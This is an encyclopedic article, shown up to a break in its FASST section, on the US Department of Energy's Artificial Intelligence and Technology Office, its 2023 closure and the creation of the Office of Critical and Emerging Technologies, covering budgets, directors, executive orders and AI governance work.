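# The US Department of Energy's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies and the closure of its earlier AI office

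## The Energy Department's first AI office, 2019 to 2023

In December 2023 the US Department of Energy (DOE) opened an Office of Critical and Emerging Technology (CET) to coordinate its research in artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors (Taylor, *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office*, 2023). Shortly afterwards, DOE confirmed that it had dissolved its Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO), which dated from 2019. A DOE spokesperson said AITO's work was moving chiefly to the Office of the Chief Information Officer (OCIO) and the Office of Science, rather than to CET, according to FedScoop's *Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office’s work transferred to other agency subgroups*.

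### How the department is arranged

A secretary in the President's cabinet heads DOE, with a deputy secretary and several under secretaries below. The under secretaries supervise program offices, such as the Office of Science, the Office of Nuclear Energy and the Office of Electricity, and these offices decide what research to fund from their own budgets. The Office of Science is the largest federal funder of fundamental research in the physical sciences, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, is part of DOE and has its own administrator. DOE's 17 national laboratories, including Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore, do much of the hands-on science, and a single laboratory may work for several program offices at once.

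AI spread through this structure because the program offices pay people to solve problems, and anyone with a problem and the money to work on it could use machine learning as a method without asking anyone else in the department. AITO's website, *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, as archived in January 2021, linked to accounts of AI in fossil energy research, in climate work at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory and in a project with the National Cancer Institute to screen new drugs. Fred Streitz, AITO's chief AI scientist, said that all of the department's offices were using AI in some form, according to Federal News Network's *‘It’s going to touch everything.’ Energy Department weaves AI into mission-critical work*. AI work remained spread across the department after AITO closed. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) includes offices ranging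 from nuclear energy and environmental cleanup to intelligence and the general counsel.

Congress sets the department's budget one fiscal year at a time. Each fiscal year starts on October 1 of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2023 ran from October 2022 to September 2023. Some months before it starts, the President sends Congress a budget request, and each department adds a long justification. The request is good evidence of what the administration wants, but an office can spend only what Congress enacts, and the two amounts can differ widely. For OCIO, which runs DOE's information technology and cybersecurity, the Department of Energy's *FY 2023 Congressional Budget Justification* lists $140.2 million enacted for fiscal 2021 and $233.7 million requested for fiscal 2023, an increase of two thirds. It repeats the 2021 figure for fiscal 2022 because Congress had not yet passed a full budget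 for that year and was funding the government through a stopgap law called a continuing resolution.

AITO had no research program comparable in scale to those of the offices it was supposed to coordinate. It had four federal employees and about $2.5 million a year, listed in that justification under departmental administration, the account that also pays for DOE's lawyers, press officers and personnel staff. According to the same document, each program office held a portfolio of AI investments and projects, while AITO reviewed the portfolios, looked for gaps and recommended programs to fill them. A program office could presumably decline to follow a recommendation.

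### Founding and directors

Energy Secretary Rick Perry announced AITO himself on September 6, 2019, in an onstage conversation with Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, at a summit in California, according to Nextgov's *Energy Unveils Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office* (2019). Perry told the audience that the office would be able to transform "a lot of different areas in this country."

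The Department of Energy's formal announcement, *Secretary Perry Stands Up Office for Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2019), presented AITO as a "coordinating hub" for AI work across the department and as part of President Trump's call for a national AI strategy. Perry said the office would concentrate existing efforts and help AI researchers outside the government find partners and get access to federal data, models and high-performance computers. However, the announcement moved no program, laboratory or budget into the new office.

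Both reasons rested on DOE's computers. Perry told the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that November that DOE had the two most powerful supercomputers in the world and four of the ten fastest, with three even faster machines on the way, and that it was working on hundreds of AI projects (Department of Energy, *Secretary Perry Addresses the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*). The argument has some force, because training and running large models takes computing power, and few civilian agencies had a comparable amount. But the machines belonged to the laboratories and to the program offices that paid for them, so AITO could advertise them and broker access to them but did not control them.

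The office's vision, according to AITO's archived page, was to make DOE the government's "lead agency in the civilian use of artificial intelligence." Its mission was to speed up the delivery of AI tools, expand AI development across the department, align AI applications with DOE's main missions and build partnerships with public and private organizations. It reported to Paul Dabbar, the Under Secretary for Science, according to ASME's *Department of Energy Announces New Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office*.

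AITO had no permanent head for its first five months. Dabbar swore in Cheryl Ingstad as its first director on February 4, 2020, according to the Department of Energy's *Cheryl Ingstad Sworn in as Director of DOE's Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* (2020). According to the department's official biography, *Cheryl Ingstad*, she came from the manufacturer 3M, where she had led work on turning machine learning research into products, and before that had been an early leader in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Information Operations Branch. Both pages date AITO's creation to September 5, 2019, the day before Perry's announcement, and call it "the central body responsible for the development, coordination and application" of AI, a much broader role than that of a coordinating hub. A very small staff could handle coordination but plainly could not be responsible for developing and applying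 AI across 17 laboratories, and the later budget papers return to more modest language.

Pamela Isom was acting director by April 2021, three months into the Biden administration, and became permanent director that August (Department of Energy, *Welcome Mrs. Pamela K. Isom as the new Director*, 2021). Her predecessor had a background in commercial research, while Isom had worked on the department's own systems as a deputy chief information officer since July 2018. The office's goals also changed with the administration and now included climate resilience and energy justice. In *Improving AI Strategic Coordination*, an interview with Keegan for the IBM Center for The Business of Government, Isom said the new focus built on the successes and lessons of the previous leadership. She said the office by then had three parts, which handled leadership and administration, reviews of the AI portfolio,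 and strategy and partnerships.

### What AITO produced

AITO did a lot of publicity in its first year or so. It published ten newsletters between November 2019 and late 2020, attended the CES technology show and profiled laboratory scientists. Its news page listed $600 million for a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, up to $40 million for AI research at DOE's scientific facilities, and a share in more than $1 billion of awards for AI and quantum research institutes. AITO's budget was too small for any of this money to have been its own. The item on the page that belonged to the office was the First Five Consortium of August 2020, a partnership to build AI tools for first responders.

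The Department of Energy's *AITO Program Plan* (2021) gives a fuller list of the office's work, with selected accomplishments for fiscal 2021. The consortium worked on a system for predicting wildfires. AITO trained DOE executives in AI, analyzed the risks of conversational AI, held listening sessions for a departmental AI strategy and arranged intelligence briefings. It started a framework for international partnerships, with India and the Netherlands among the first partners. It also advised the department on White House instructions for regulating AI in the private sector and on Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, which covered trustworthy AI inside the government. Although the office chose these highlights itself, most are meetings, training and advice, which is roughly what one would expect from a staff of four. The next year, AITO led a research challenge for students across DOE,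 and some AI systems were independently tested for program offices.

### The AI Risk Management Playbook

The AI Risk Management Playbook, one item on the 2021 list, was a searchable catalog of things that can go wrong with an AI system, with a suggested remedy for each. Isom said in October 2021 that it held more than 100 risks, which users could filter by type of risk, stage in a system's life or principle of trustworthy AI, according to MeriTalk's *DoE Director on Agency’s Plan to Advance Trustworthy AI*.

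*Cybersecurity Awareness* (Department of Energy, 2021), a set of slides that AITO prepared the same month, illustrates this advice. The slides divide the life of an AI system into five stages, with questions for each: the supply chain for hardware and software, the acquisition of data, the development of the model, its deployment, and its predictions. For example, a laboratory team training a model on images from an outside vendor would ask at the data stage who had compiled and labeled the images, and whether anyone had cleaned and encrypted them. The risk is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples so that the model learns the wrong thing. To prevent this, the slides recommend a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled the data. Once the model was running, the team would ask who could see its outputs and whether an outsider could work backwards from them to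 the training data, which is called an inversion attack.

The version of 2022 had 138 risks. Stanford Law School's *Prioritizing AI Risk Analysis through DOE’s AI Risk Management Playbook* has a count of them under the nine principles of Executive Order 13960:

| Principle | Risks |
|---|---|
| Accurate, reliable and effective | 46 |
| Safe, secure and resilient | 25 |
| Lawful and respectful of the nation's values | 15 |
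| Accountable | 14 |
| Purposeful and performance-driven | 11 |
| Regularly monitored | 8 |
| Responsible and traceable | 8 |
| Understandable | 6 |
| Transparent | 5 |

The first two principles take up just over half of the catalog. The Stanford Law School commentator thinks this shows how DOE views AI risk, though the shorter entries are not necessarily less serious. The emphasis would suit a department concerned with power grids and weapons, where a wrong answer or a successful attack can do physical damage. But the counts depend partly on how finely the catalog divides each subject, and security is easy to divide into many parts.

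In March 2022 Isom said that the playbook was still available only to DOE staff and that a public version would follow in fiscal 2023, according to MeriTalk's *DoE to Release AI Risk Management Playbook in FY2023*. AITO was then working on it with the Defense Department, NASA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was writing its own risk framework and planned to draw on parts of the playbook. The public version came out in mid-August 2022, about six weeks before fiscal 2023 began.

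The playbook appears to have been optional. Cooper (2022), in *DOE Unveils Playbook for Building Risk Management Into AI Use, Development*, called it a reference guide whose risks and remedies users could customize, and Isom said it should complement existing frameworks without replacing them. Any obligations came from other sources, such as Executive Order 13960, which required agencies to keep an inventory of their AI projects. It is unclear how many DOE teams used the playbook.

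### The AI Advancement Council and the office's last year

AITO's other lasting product was the AI Advancement Council, which it set up in 2022 to make decisions about AI across the department. MeriTalk reported that the council dated from April and that Isom led it. But DOE's fiscal 2023 budget justification lists the co-chairs as the Under Secretary for Science and Innovation and the Administrator of the NNSA, who both oversaw very large research programs. It describes AITO as the council's founder, "steward of operations" and executive secretariat, which meant that AITO ran the council's day-to-day business. The justification is the better guide because it comes from the department and identifies the chairs. A task force on responsible and trustworthy AI, with members from the program offices and the laboratories, was to write principles for the department and work out how to test AI systems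 against them.

The arrangement made sense for an office with so little money because it brought AITO's recommendations to people who could fund them. It also meant that the council could continue without AITO if someone else took over the record-keeping.

Isom stepped down on September 9, 2022, as a DOE spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk, less than a month after the playbook's public release. It is unclear who led AITO in 2023 or whether the office was still the council's secretariat by then. The fiscal 2023 justification shows that DOE planned for AITO to continue in that role, but the department wrote that document in 2022, while Isom was still director.

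## What the founding documents say about the new office

Three documents describe how and why DOE set up CET: President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, DOE's announcement of December 12, 2023, and a chapter in the budget justification DOE sent to Congress in March 2024. They are good evidence of what the President ordered and the reasons DOE gave, but much weaker evidence of unstated motives. They also can't show whether the office was effective, because it was only about three months old when the last of them came out.

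### The instruction in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Secretary of Energy to "establish an office to coordinate development of AI and other critical and emerging ..." (Federal Register, 2023). This instruction is in section 5.2(g)(v), the last of five tasks listed for the Secretary. The office was to cover all of DOE's programs and its 17 national laboratories. Executive orders direct federal agencies but cannot give them money, so the order could not fund the office.

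The instruction does not name the office, set its budget or reporting line, or mention AITO. AI is the only technology it specifies. For the others, section 3(h) of the order refers to a list that the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, published in February 2022. DOE had 180 days to comply, until late April 2024, and opened the office after 43.

The other four tasks were a public report on AI and the electric grid, tools for building foundation models (large AI models that people can adapt to many uses) for science, work with outside groups on climate risks, and wider partnerships to use DOE's computers. All five tasks shared the stated goal of strengthening the country's resilience to climate change and building "an equitable clean energy economy." Press coverage of the launch picked up the climate theme, including in the headline of McDonnell (2023), *The US has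 a new plan for wielding AI to fight climate change*. *DOE launches AI office* (Dabbs, 2023) reported that Biden had tasked the office with leading AI development to address climate risks, speed up clean energy and make the grid more reliable.

The instruction for the office gives it no purpose beyond coordination. The words about climate risks and the grid come from a separate task, the fourth, on partnerships. The budget chapter of the following March does not mention climate. Climate therefore looks more like the heading under which the White House placed the office than a limit on its work.

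### The launch

DOE announced the office on December 12, 2023, in a statement that survives in OrangeSlices AI's *DOE Launches New Office to Coordinate Critical and Emerging Technology*. The statement named Helena Fu as the office's director and DOE's chief AI officer. It placed the office under the Under Secretary for Science and Innovation and called it a "single point of contact" on these technologies. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said the office would draw on DOE's scientists "in the interest of American security and competitiveness." The statement did not mention AITO, whose dissolution DOE confirmed days later.

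According to MeriTalk, the office's website listed three missions: "amplify" DOE's expertise, coordinate the department's interests across its programs and laboratories to inform policymaking, and develop partnerships with industry and universities. Two of these missions involve groups outside the department. DOE wanted the office to represent it to the White House and to companies at least as much as to organize its internal work.

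### Four fields and three executive orders

The fullest account of the remit is the eight-page chapter on CET in the Department of Energy's *FY 2025 Congressional Justification*. The office had "primary responsibility" for coordinating the department's efforts in four fields:

- AI and machine learning.
- Quantum information science and technology, which exploits the behavior of matter at very small scales for computing, communication and sensing.
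- Biotechnology, including biomanufacturing, genomics, synthetic biology (redesigning organisms at the genetic level) and the surveillance and detection of pandemics.
- Semiconductors and microelectronics, meaning computer chips and the research behind them.

DOE is equipped to work on pandemic detection because its laboratories have long studied genomes and have the computers to analyze them. According to Fu (2023), in *Testimony of Helena Fu*, the laboratories worked with universities and hardware companies during the COVID-19 pandemic on an AI model that treated the virus's genome as a language, to understand how the virus was evolving.

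The Department of Energy's web page *Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* gives CET specific tasks in only one of its four fields, AI. The office coordinates AI development across the department and leads the work on AI governance, which means the rules for using AI safely at DOE and its laboratories. The entries on biotechnology, quantum science and microelectronics describe only what DOE and the laboratories do. This is only a web page, but the focus on AI fits an office that was created because of an order on AI.

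CET's first job was to coordinate DOE's part in three executive orders, the largest of which was Executive Order 14110. Besides the five tasks above, that order required DOE to start a pilot program aimed at training 500 new researchers by 2025. Section 4.1(b) also required DOE to build tools for checking whether an AI model's outputs could pose nuclear, chemical, biological or energy-security threats, along with testbeds (facilities for running such tests), according to the Federal Register. The order assigned these duties to the Secretary of Energy. CET was to track who in the department was doing what and help when work stalled.

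The White House's *Executive Order 14081* on biotechnology, dated September 12, 2022, gave DOE 180 days to report on how biotechnology and biomanufacturing could help address climate change, for example by storing carbon. That deadline passed in March 2023, nine months before CET opened, so the new office could not have helped meet it. Only the order's continuing duties remained, such as supporting bioenergy research and helping promising biotechnologies grow from laboratory to factory scale.

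The third was Executive Order 14080, issued on August 25, 2022, to implement the CHIPS Act, a law that funds semiconductor research and manufacturing. It gave DOE a smaller role. The White House's *Executive Order on the Implementation of the CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022) lists the Secretary of Energy as one member of a steering council under three White House co-chairs. CET would presumably have prepared the department's positions for that council.

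An office based on executive orders is vulnerable because a later President can withdraw them. President Trump rescinded the biotechnology order on March 14, 2025, as Bergeson and Hutton reported. The AI order is also now defunct, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

### What the office could not do

CET's job was "setting a vision and coordinating across the department," not doing research, as Fu said a month after the launch in The Hill's *Managing emerging technology at the Energy Department*. The budget chapter supports this, because all the money DOE requested for the office was for "program direction," the budget term for salaries, travel and other running costs.

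The office was not a regulator either. Fu told McDonnell that DOE would look for weaknesses and possible abuses in AI systems and pass its findings to other agencies, which might write rules. She said DOE would supply the "meat and bones" of regulation.

None of the three documents gives CET the power to approve, redirect or stop a program office's spending, a power AITO had also lacked. The budget chapter mostly describes the work of a staff office: tracking progress on the executive orders, collecting answers to White House requests for information, briefing DOE's leaders, and organizing meetings and workshops. For example, if the White House asked what DOE was doing to test AI models, CET would gather replies from the program offices and laboratories and send back one answer. It could ask an office to do more testing, but the office would still decide what to pay for.

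### DOE's reasons

DOE's main argument for the office was that its expertise was too scattered. The budget chapter names 12 offices with relevant skills, including the Office of Science, the NNSA and International Affairs, as well as the 17 laboratories. The December announcement had named ten of the 12, omitting OCIO and the Office of Technology Transitions. The expertise was scattered enough that Fu, the official in charge of coordination, told The Hill it was hard to say how many AI research projects DOE had, although it was spending a billion dollars a year on technology that enables AI.

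But scattered work is not necessarily a problem. A nuclear engineer and a grid planner need different models, and both may do better work close to the people who will use the results. The budget chapter gives no example of two offices paying for the same thing, or of a project that failed because one laboratory didn't know what another had built. Either would strengthen the case for coordination. Perry made much the same argument for AITO in 2019, and four years of a coordinating office had evidently not solved the problem. That could mean that DOE needs such an office permanently, or that a small office without money can't do much about it.

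The wish for a "unified Departmental voice" had a more practical basis. Executive Order 14110 gave directives to more than 20 agencies, according to the Department of Energy's slides on the office's work, *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024). Many of DOE's tasks required it to consult or work with other agencies, including the Department of Commerce and the National Science Foundation. Without a single point of contact, a Commerce official with a question about AI testing would have had to work out which of a dozen offices to call. Creating one is a sensible solution, and it doesn't require power over budgets.

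Fu also said openly that she wanted more recognition for DOE. She told The Hill that the department's work in these fields often goes unnoticed because "we have the word 'energy' in our agency name," and she told McDonnell that DOE needed to get better at "making ourselves known." This is a reasonable aim for a department that needs Congress to fund its computers, but it is also an institutional interest, and it appears in the formal documents only in softer terms, such as "amplify." These sources don't show whether DOE had other motives, such as keeping ahead of rival agencies.

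DOE's third reason was how fast AI was growing. Fu told the House Energy and Commerce Committee on December 13, the day after the launch, that other governments were investing heavily, that China was copying the model of DOE's national laboratories, and that people were discovering new capabilities in AI models after their public release. These are reasons to do more research and testing, and to do it quickly. They are weaker reasons to create a coordinating office, and they do little to explain why it should also cover quantum science and microelectronics. None of the founding documents addresses why DOE needed a new office when it could have asked for a larger AITO.

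The gain from combining AI with other fields is a better reason for putting all four in one office. The fields depend on each other because AI needs efficient chips and biologists increasingly need AI. Fu's testimony has several examples. DOE's spending on supercomputers helped develop parts of the graphics processors that now train large AI models, and over two decades its laboratories cut the energy needed for a given amount of computing by a factor of 200. Fusion researchers used AI to predict instabilities in plasma, the hot gas inside a reactor. However, all of these successes came before CET existed, so DOE scientists could combine fields without it.

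The argument is more convincing for risks than for discoveries. To test whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear device or spread a dangerous virus, DOE needs AI researchers, large computers, weapons experts with access to classified information, and biologists who can judge whether the model's advice would work. These people work for different laboratories, which report to different under secretaries. Individual scientists may have little reason to arrange such a test, since it falls outside their usual programs. Section 4.1(b) of the order required DOE to develop tools for this kind of work.

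### The reporting line and the AI Advancement Council

DOE explained in the budget chapter why the office reported to the Under Secretary for Science and Innovation. This under secretary oversaw most of the department's work on these technologies through the Office of Science and the applied energy offices, which together ran 13 of the 17 laboratories. The office had no money of its own, so it needed a superior with authority over the program offices, and this under secretary had authority over most of them.

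The other four laboratories, including the NNSA's three weapons laboratories, were outside this chain of command. That was a serious gap for an office that had to coordinate tests for nuclear threats. The AI Advancement Council partly closed it. The deputy secretary had chartered the council, according to the Department of Energy, and its co-chairs were still the Under Secretary for Science and Innovation and the head of the NNSA. CET was to be the council's executive secretariat, so it could raise problems with both co-chairs even though it reported to only one.

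AITO had also served as the secretariat under the fiscal 2023 plan, so CET took on at least that function from AITO. The council's charter was about AI. The budget chapter describes biotechnology, microelectronics and quantum science as additional areas that CET would organize, but it doesn't name a similar council for any of them.

### Helena Fu's two roles

Fu worked on energy and science at the US Embassy in Beijing from 2012 to 2018, then led work on research security at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and ran international science cooperation for DOE's Office of Science, according to the Department of Energy's *Helena Fu*. Before joining CET, she handled technology and national security at the National Security Council and then advised the Under Secretary for Science and Innovation.

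On launch day, Dabbs described her as already being DOE's "director of critical and emerging technology." DOE may have given her the job before it announced the office, but the phrase could just as easily be shorthand for her new title.

Fu's background was in policy and planning, whereas Ingstad, AITO's first director, had led machine learning work at a company. Fu told The Hill that she did "not profess to be an expert" in the technologies and that her skill was in bringing the parts of the department together. She seems a reasonable choice for an office that did no research. David Sandalow, a former senior DOE official at Columbia University, called her "an extremely capable DOE veteran," according to McDonnell.

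Her directorship followed from section 5.2 of Executive Order 14110, on developing technology, and her post as chief AI officer came from section 10.1(b), on how the government itself uses AI. Under section 10.1(b), every agency's chief AI officer coordinates the agency's use of AI, promotes innovation and manages the risks. The White House budget office had 150 days to issue detailed guidance, and agencies then had 60 more to name an officer, so DOE could have waited until about May 2024.

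The order did not require one person to hold both posts, and DOE's documents give no explicit reason for combining them. DOE probably did so because the jobs overlap more there than they would elsewhere. A laboratory that builds an AI model to analyze its own experiments is both developing AI and using it, and one official can follow both. The budget chapter places the chief AI officer inside CET and makes that person responsible for "AI governance and vision." Having the same official promote AI and manage its risks creates some tension, but the order had already defined the job that way.

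Some of DOE's AI responsibilities fell outside Fu's role. On the day of the launch, Ann Dunkin, DOE's chief information officer, said that her office would soon announce its own responsible AI officer, according to MeriTalk. That official would handle AI within the department's information technology.

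## Where the first AI office's work went

In December 2023, just after CET's launch, a DOE spokesperson confirmed to FedScoop that DOE had dissolved AITO and said that other parts of the department would absorb its work, "particularly" OCIO and the Office of Science. This statement is the most direct evidence of what happened to AITO's work. Budget documents from earlier that year show that DOE had planned to stop funding AITO months before President Biden ordered the department to create a new office.

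### The spokesperson's statement

The spokesperson first discussed CET, saying that the recent growth of AI called for a "dedicated, cross-departmental effort" and that Biden's order had directed DOE to create an office to coordinate the work. The spokesperson then discussed AITO but did not describe CET as its replacement. The wording doesn't rule out a role for CET, though, because "particularly" allows for other destinations and FedScoop reported that "much of" AITO's work, but not all of it, had moved.

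The spokesperson's statement is good evidence of where DOE meant most of the work to go. Saying that the new AI office was replacing the old one would have been simpler, so the spokesperson probably named two other offices because that was the plan. The statement is weaker evidence of what happened next, since "will be absorbed" suggests that DOE hadn't finished the move. The spokesperson also didn't say which office would take which tasks. AITO had reviewed research portfolios, published advice on AI risks, trained executives and run a council, and any of these could have gone to either office.

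FedScoop also reported that Bridget Carper, OCIO's deputy chief information officer for architecture, engineering, technology and innovation, became DOE's responsible AI official. Ann Dunkin, the chief information officer, had promised such an appointment on the day CET opened. It is unclear whether anyone at AITO had held the title before Carper. If someone had, the job clearly moved from AITO to OCIO. If the post was new, the appointment shows only that OCIO was taking on more responsibility for AI at about the time AITO closed.

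### AITO's budget

Congress provided $2.5 million for AITO in fiscal 2021 and $1 million in fiscal 2022. DOE asked for $2.608 million for fiscal 2023, but Congress provided $1 million again. DOE requested nothing for fiscal 2024, according to its *FY 2024 Congressional Justification*.

In its 2023 request, written in 2022, DOE still sought to restore AITO to its old size, but Congress refused. These figures therefore don't reflect a steady decision by DOE to shrink the office. The department gave up on separate funding only in the 2024 request, which President Biden submitted on March 9, 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. Pamela Isom, AITO's last known director, left between the two requests.

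A budget of $1 million would have covered little beyond AITO's staff. The office had four employees under the fiscal 2023 plan. OCIO's salaries and benefits came to about $217,000 per employee that year, and at that rate four people would have cost $866,000, leaving $134,000 for contractors, travel and everything else. AITO's actual costs may have been different, and it may have had fewer people by then. But such a small budget could explain why DOE decided a separate office was no longer worth having.

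DOE's budget request has no chapter on AITO, where one would expect to find the reasons for closing it. The budget table lists AITO between International Affairs and OCIO, but the chapter on International Affairs is followed directly by the one on OCIO. The overview counts 13 programs in the account, which matches the table only if AITO is left out. DOE does not seem to have been trying to save money, since it requested increases for all 13 other offices and a 39% increase for the account as a whole, from $383.6 million to $534.1 million.

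The request also shows no sign of AITO's work moving to OCIO. DOE asked for $30.2 million more for OCIO and attributed the whole increase to cybersecurity, advanced wireless technology, a technology services program, and higher pay and running costs. It planned for 143 OCIO employees in both years. Staffing also stayed level, at 33, in the budget line that covers the Secretary and the under secretary to whom CET later reported. These offices could have taken on AITO's tasks with their existing staff, but DOE didn't budget for additional employees.

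The Office of Science has a separate account, where $1 million would be very hard to spot. For 2024, the House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 118-126* recommended $295 million for that office's mathematics and computer science research alone.

Congress did not order the closure, as far as the committee reports show. The House committee and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 118-72* both recommended holding the administration account at its 2023 level, and neither mentioned AITO when discussing that account. The office's small size doesn't fully explain the omission, because the Senate committee singled out $1 million for the Arctic Energy Office in the same passage. The committees may have agreed with DOE, or they may not have considered AITO at all.

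Stopgap laws then funded the government until March 9, 2024, when Biden signed the 2024 budget. DOE had closed AITO about three months earlier, without waiting for Congress to settle the office's funding.

The zero request proves that DOE intended to stop funding AITO separately. It doesn't prove that DOE had already decided to abolish the office, because a DOE office can draw on money outside its own budget line. OCIO, for example, expected $153.8 million on top of its 2024 request, from a fund for shared services and from the offices that buy its IT support. DOE could have kept AITO as a small team inside a larger office, with the same name and the same people. The spokesperson's confirmation in December is the evidence that it did not. (The name did return in 2025, on the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, a web page about a quite different project.)

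### Was CET the successor?

On its face, CET seems to be AITO's successor. DOE announced CET and confirmed AITO's closure days later. CET was to take on AITO's roles as coordinator and as secretariat of the AI Advancement Council, and CET's director was also the chief AI officer. Companies and other agencies that used to bring AI questions to AITO would then have taken them to CET.

The dates are the main problem with this view. DOE sent Congress a budget without AITO more than seven months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The department might already have been planning a replacement, but the 2024 table lists none in AITO's account. It is also hard to see why a spokesperson would name the Office of Science and OCIO if CET was simply taking over.

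Alternatively, DOE may have already been winding AITO down and spreading its tasks around the department, and created CET later for other reasons. This explanation fits the budget and the spokesperson's statement better, but it makes the overlap between the two offices look like a coincidence. It is also incomplete, because the AI Advancement Council's secretariat ended up at CET.

The most likely sequence combines parts of both. By March 2023 DOE had decided to manage without a separately funded AI office, perhaps relying on the AI Advancement Council to keep the program offices in touch with each other. In October the executive order required DOE to have a coordinating office again. DOE then gave the new office AITO's most visible job, and the rest of the work went elsewhere. It is unclear where AITO's staff went, and if most of them moved to CET, this account would need revising.

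### Where each function went

| AITO's function | Home after December 2023 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating AI across DOE | CET | CET's budget chapter |
| Running the AI Advancement Council | CET | CET's budget chapter |
| Guiding DOE's own use of AI | CET and OCIO | Fu's and Carper's posts |
| Links with researchers and laboratories | Probably the Office of Science, partly CET | Inference from the spokesperson's statement |
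| Advice on AI risks, including the playbook | Probably OCIO | Inference from Carper's post |
| Existing outside partnerships | Unclear | None |

Only the first two rows have a DOE document that assigns the specific function to a specific office. Even for those rows, the document is a plan for CET and does not record a handover from AITO.

OCIO was already working on DOE's own use of AI before AITO closed. The 2024 request included $1.8 million for an OCIO activity called Emerging Technologies, nearly twice AITO's entire budget. It paid for specialists who looked for promising uses of new technology in the department, worked out how to limit the risks and passed their designs to a team that would build them. DOE justified the activity partly by citing Executive Order 13859, President Trump's 2019 order launching the American AI Initiative, which ASME had linked to AITO's founding. OCIO was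 also adding a Google cloud service with machine learning tools and planned to use AI to analyze security logs. OCIO could have absorbed AITO's internal work without starting anything new.

From outside, the boundary between Carper's job at OCIO and Fu's at CET looks unclear. If a program office had wanted a chatbot to sort its personnel records, the system would have run on OCIO's networks, but either official could plausibly have been responsible for deciding whether this was an acceptable use of AI.

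The Office of Science was a sensible place for AITO's links with researchers because it pays for the large civilian supercomputers that AITO could only promote. For 2024, the House Appropriations Committee recommended at least $609 million for the office's three computing centers, at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley. A researcher who wanted time on one of these machines would now deal with the office that funded it.

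But the Office of Science couldn't do this for the whole department. The NNSA has its own nuclear weapons computing program, for which the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $824 million. AITO's reviews of AI projects were supposed to cover every program office, so this part of its work fits better at CET. It is unclear whether anyone continued the reviews in their old form.

The fate of the AI Risk Management Playbook is harder to trace. OCIO seems most likely to have taken it over, given Carper's title and the amount of security advice in the catalog, but CET's responsibility for AI governance would have been an equally good reason to move it there. It may also have been left without an owner. NIST published its own AI risk framework in January 2023, after which DOE may have seen less need to keep up a separate catalog. The playbook's presence on a website would not settle the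 question, because a playbook can stay online for years without updates.

The partnerships are the least documented part of AITO's work. They included the First Five Consortium for emergency responders and early talks with India and the Netherlands. CET's general mission to develop partnerships with industry and universities could have covered the consortium. The Office of International Affairs, which connects the national laboratories with partner countries, would have been a logical office to take over the foreign partnerships, but its chapter in the 2024 request has no item on AI. Some of these partnerships may have ended before AITO closed.

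## What the new office did and what became of it

CET's public work in 2024 was almost entirely about AI. Its largest project was a plan for a national AI program, and the main bill to fund it died in Congress. The office had no appropriation of its own during this time. In November 2025, DOE apparently renamed it the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps (OSTR).

### The electric grid and security testing

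CET's first work was on the grid. Executive Order 14110 gave DOE until late April 2024 to publish a report on how AI could improve the grid. On February 21, Fu signed a request for public comments, according to the Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) Related to DOE's Responsibilities* (2024). The notice came out on March 1, with comments due by April 1, which left DOE less than four weeks to read responses of up to 25 pages each and finish the report.

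CET wanted ideas on running the grid reliably, speeding up planning and permits, and reducing climate risks. For example, it asked whether language models could help officials review permit applications faster, and whether AI could forecast how wildfires and floods would affect the power supply. It also asked about drawbacks, including how to handle liability for algorithms' decisions.

CET issued the notice, but the contact person worked in DOE's Office of Policy, which also received any mailed comments. Latitude Media's *Urgency and purpose* counts the grid report as CET's research, but the Office of Policy probably did much of the work.

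In the notice, DOE also encouraged commenters to read AITO's AI Risk Management Playbook, more than two months after confirming that AITO no longer existed. DOE evidently still considered the playbook useful, but the recommendation doesn't show who was maintaining it.

There is much less detail about CET's part in testing AI models for security risks. Fu told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on September 12, 2024, that DOE was "conducting red teaming," which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and evaluating whether people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. She covered this in part of one sentence of her written testimony and did not say which models DOE had tested or what it had found. Secrecy could explain some of that, since testing AI for nuclear risks involves classified information.

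Fu credited this work to DOE as a whole and described the NNSA as "uniquely positioned" to find and reduce AI risks in its own nuclear missions. CET therefore probably coordinated and reported on the tests, while the NNSA and the laboratories ran them.

The only testbed that Fu described at any length was PolicyAI, which was for language models that could help with environmental reviews, for example by sorting public comments. It was part of VoltAIc, an initiative that DOE had announced in April 2024 to speed up permits for energy projects.

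### Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology

CET's most ambitious project was the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) initiative. According to *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (Dabbs, 2024), DOE published the details on July 16, 2024, and promised to "build the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems." DOE needed funding from Congress to build them.

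Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had introduced a bill to establish the program six days earlier. Under the U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), DOE would have had four main tasks:

- Collect and clean scientific data for training AI, including results from its own research.
- Build or buy energy-efficient computers for both open and classified work.
- Develop foundation models for science and national security, and study how to make them safe.
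- Adapt those models to particular problems.

Each task would build on the one before it. For example, DOE could assemble its geological data, train a general model on it using a laboratory supercomputer, and then adapt the model to look for critical minerals. Fu mentioned minerals to the Senate committee as one use for FASST, along with controlling the electric grid and modernizing the nuclear deterrent.

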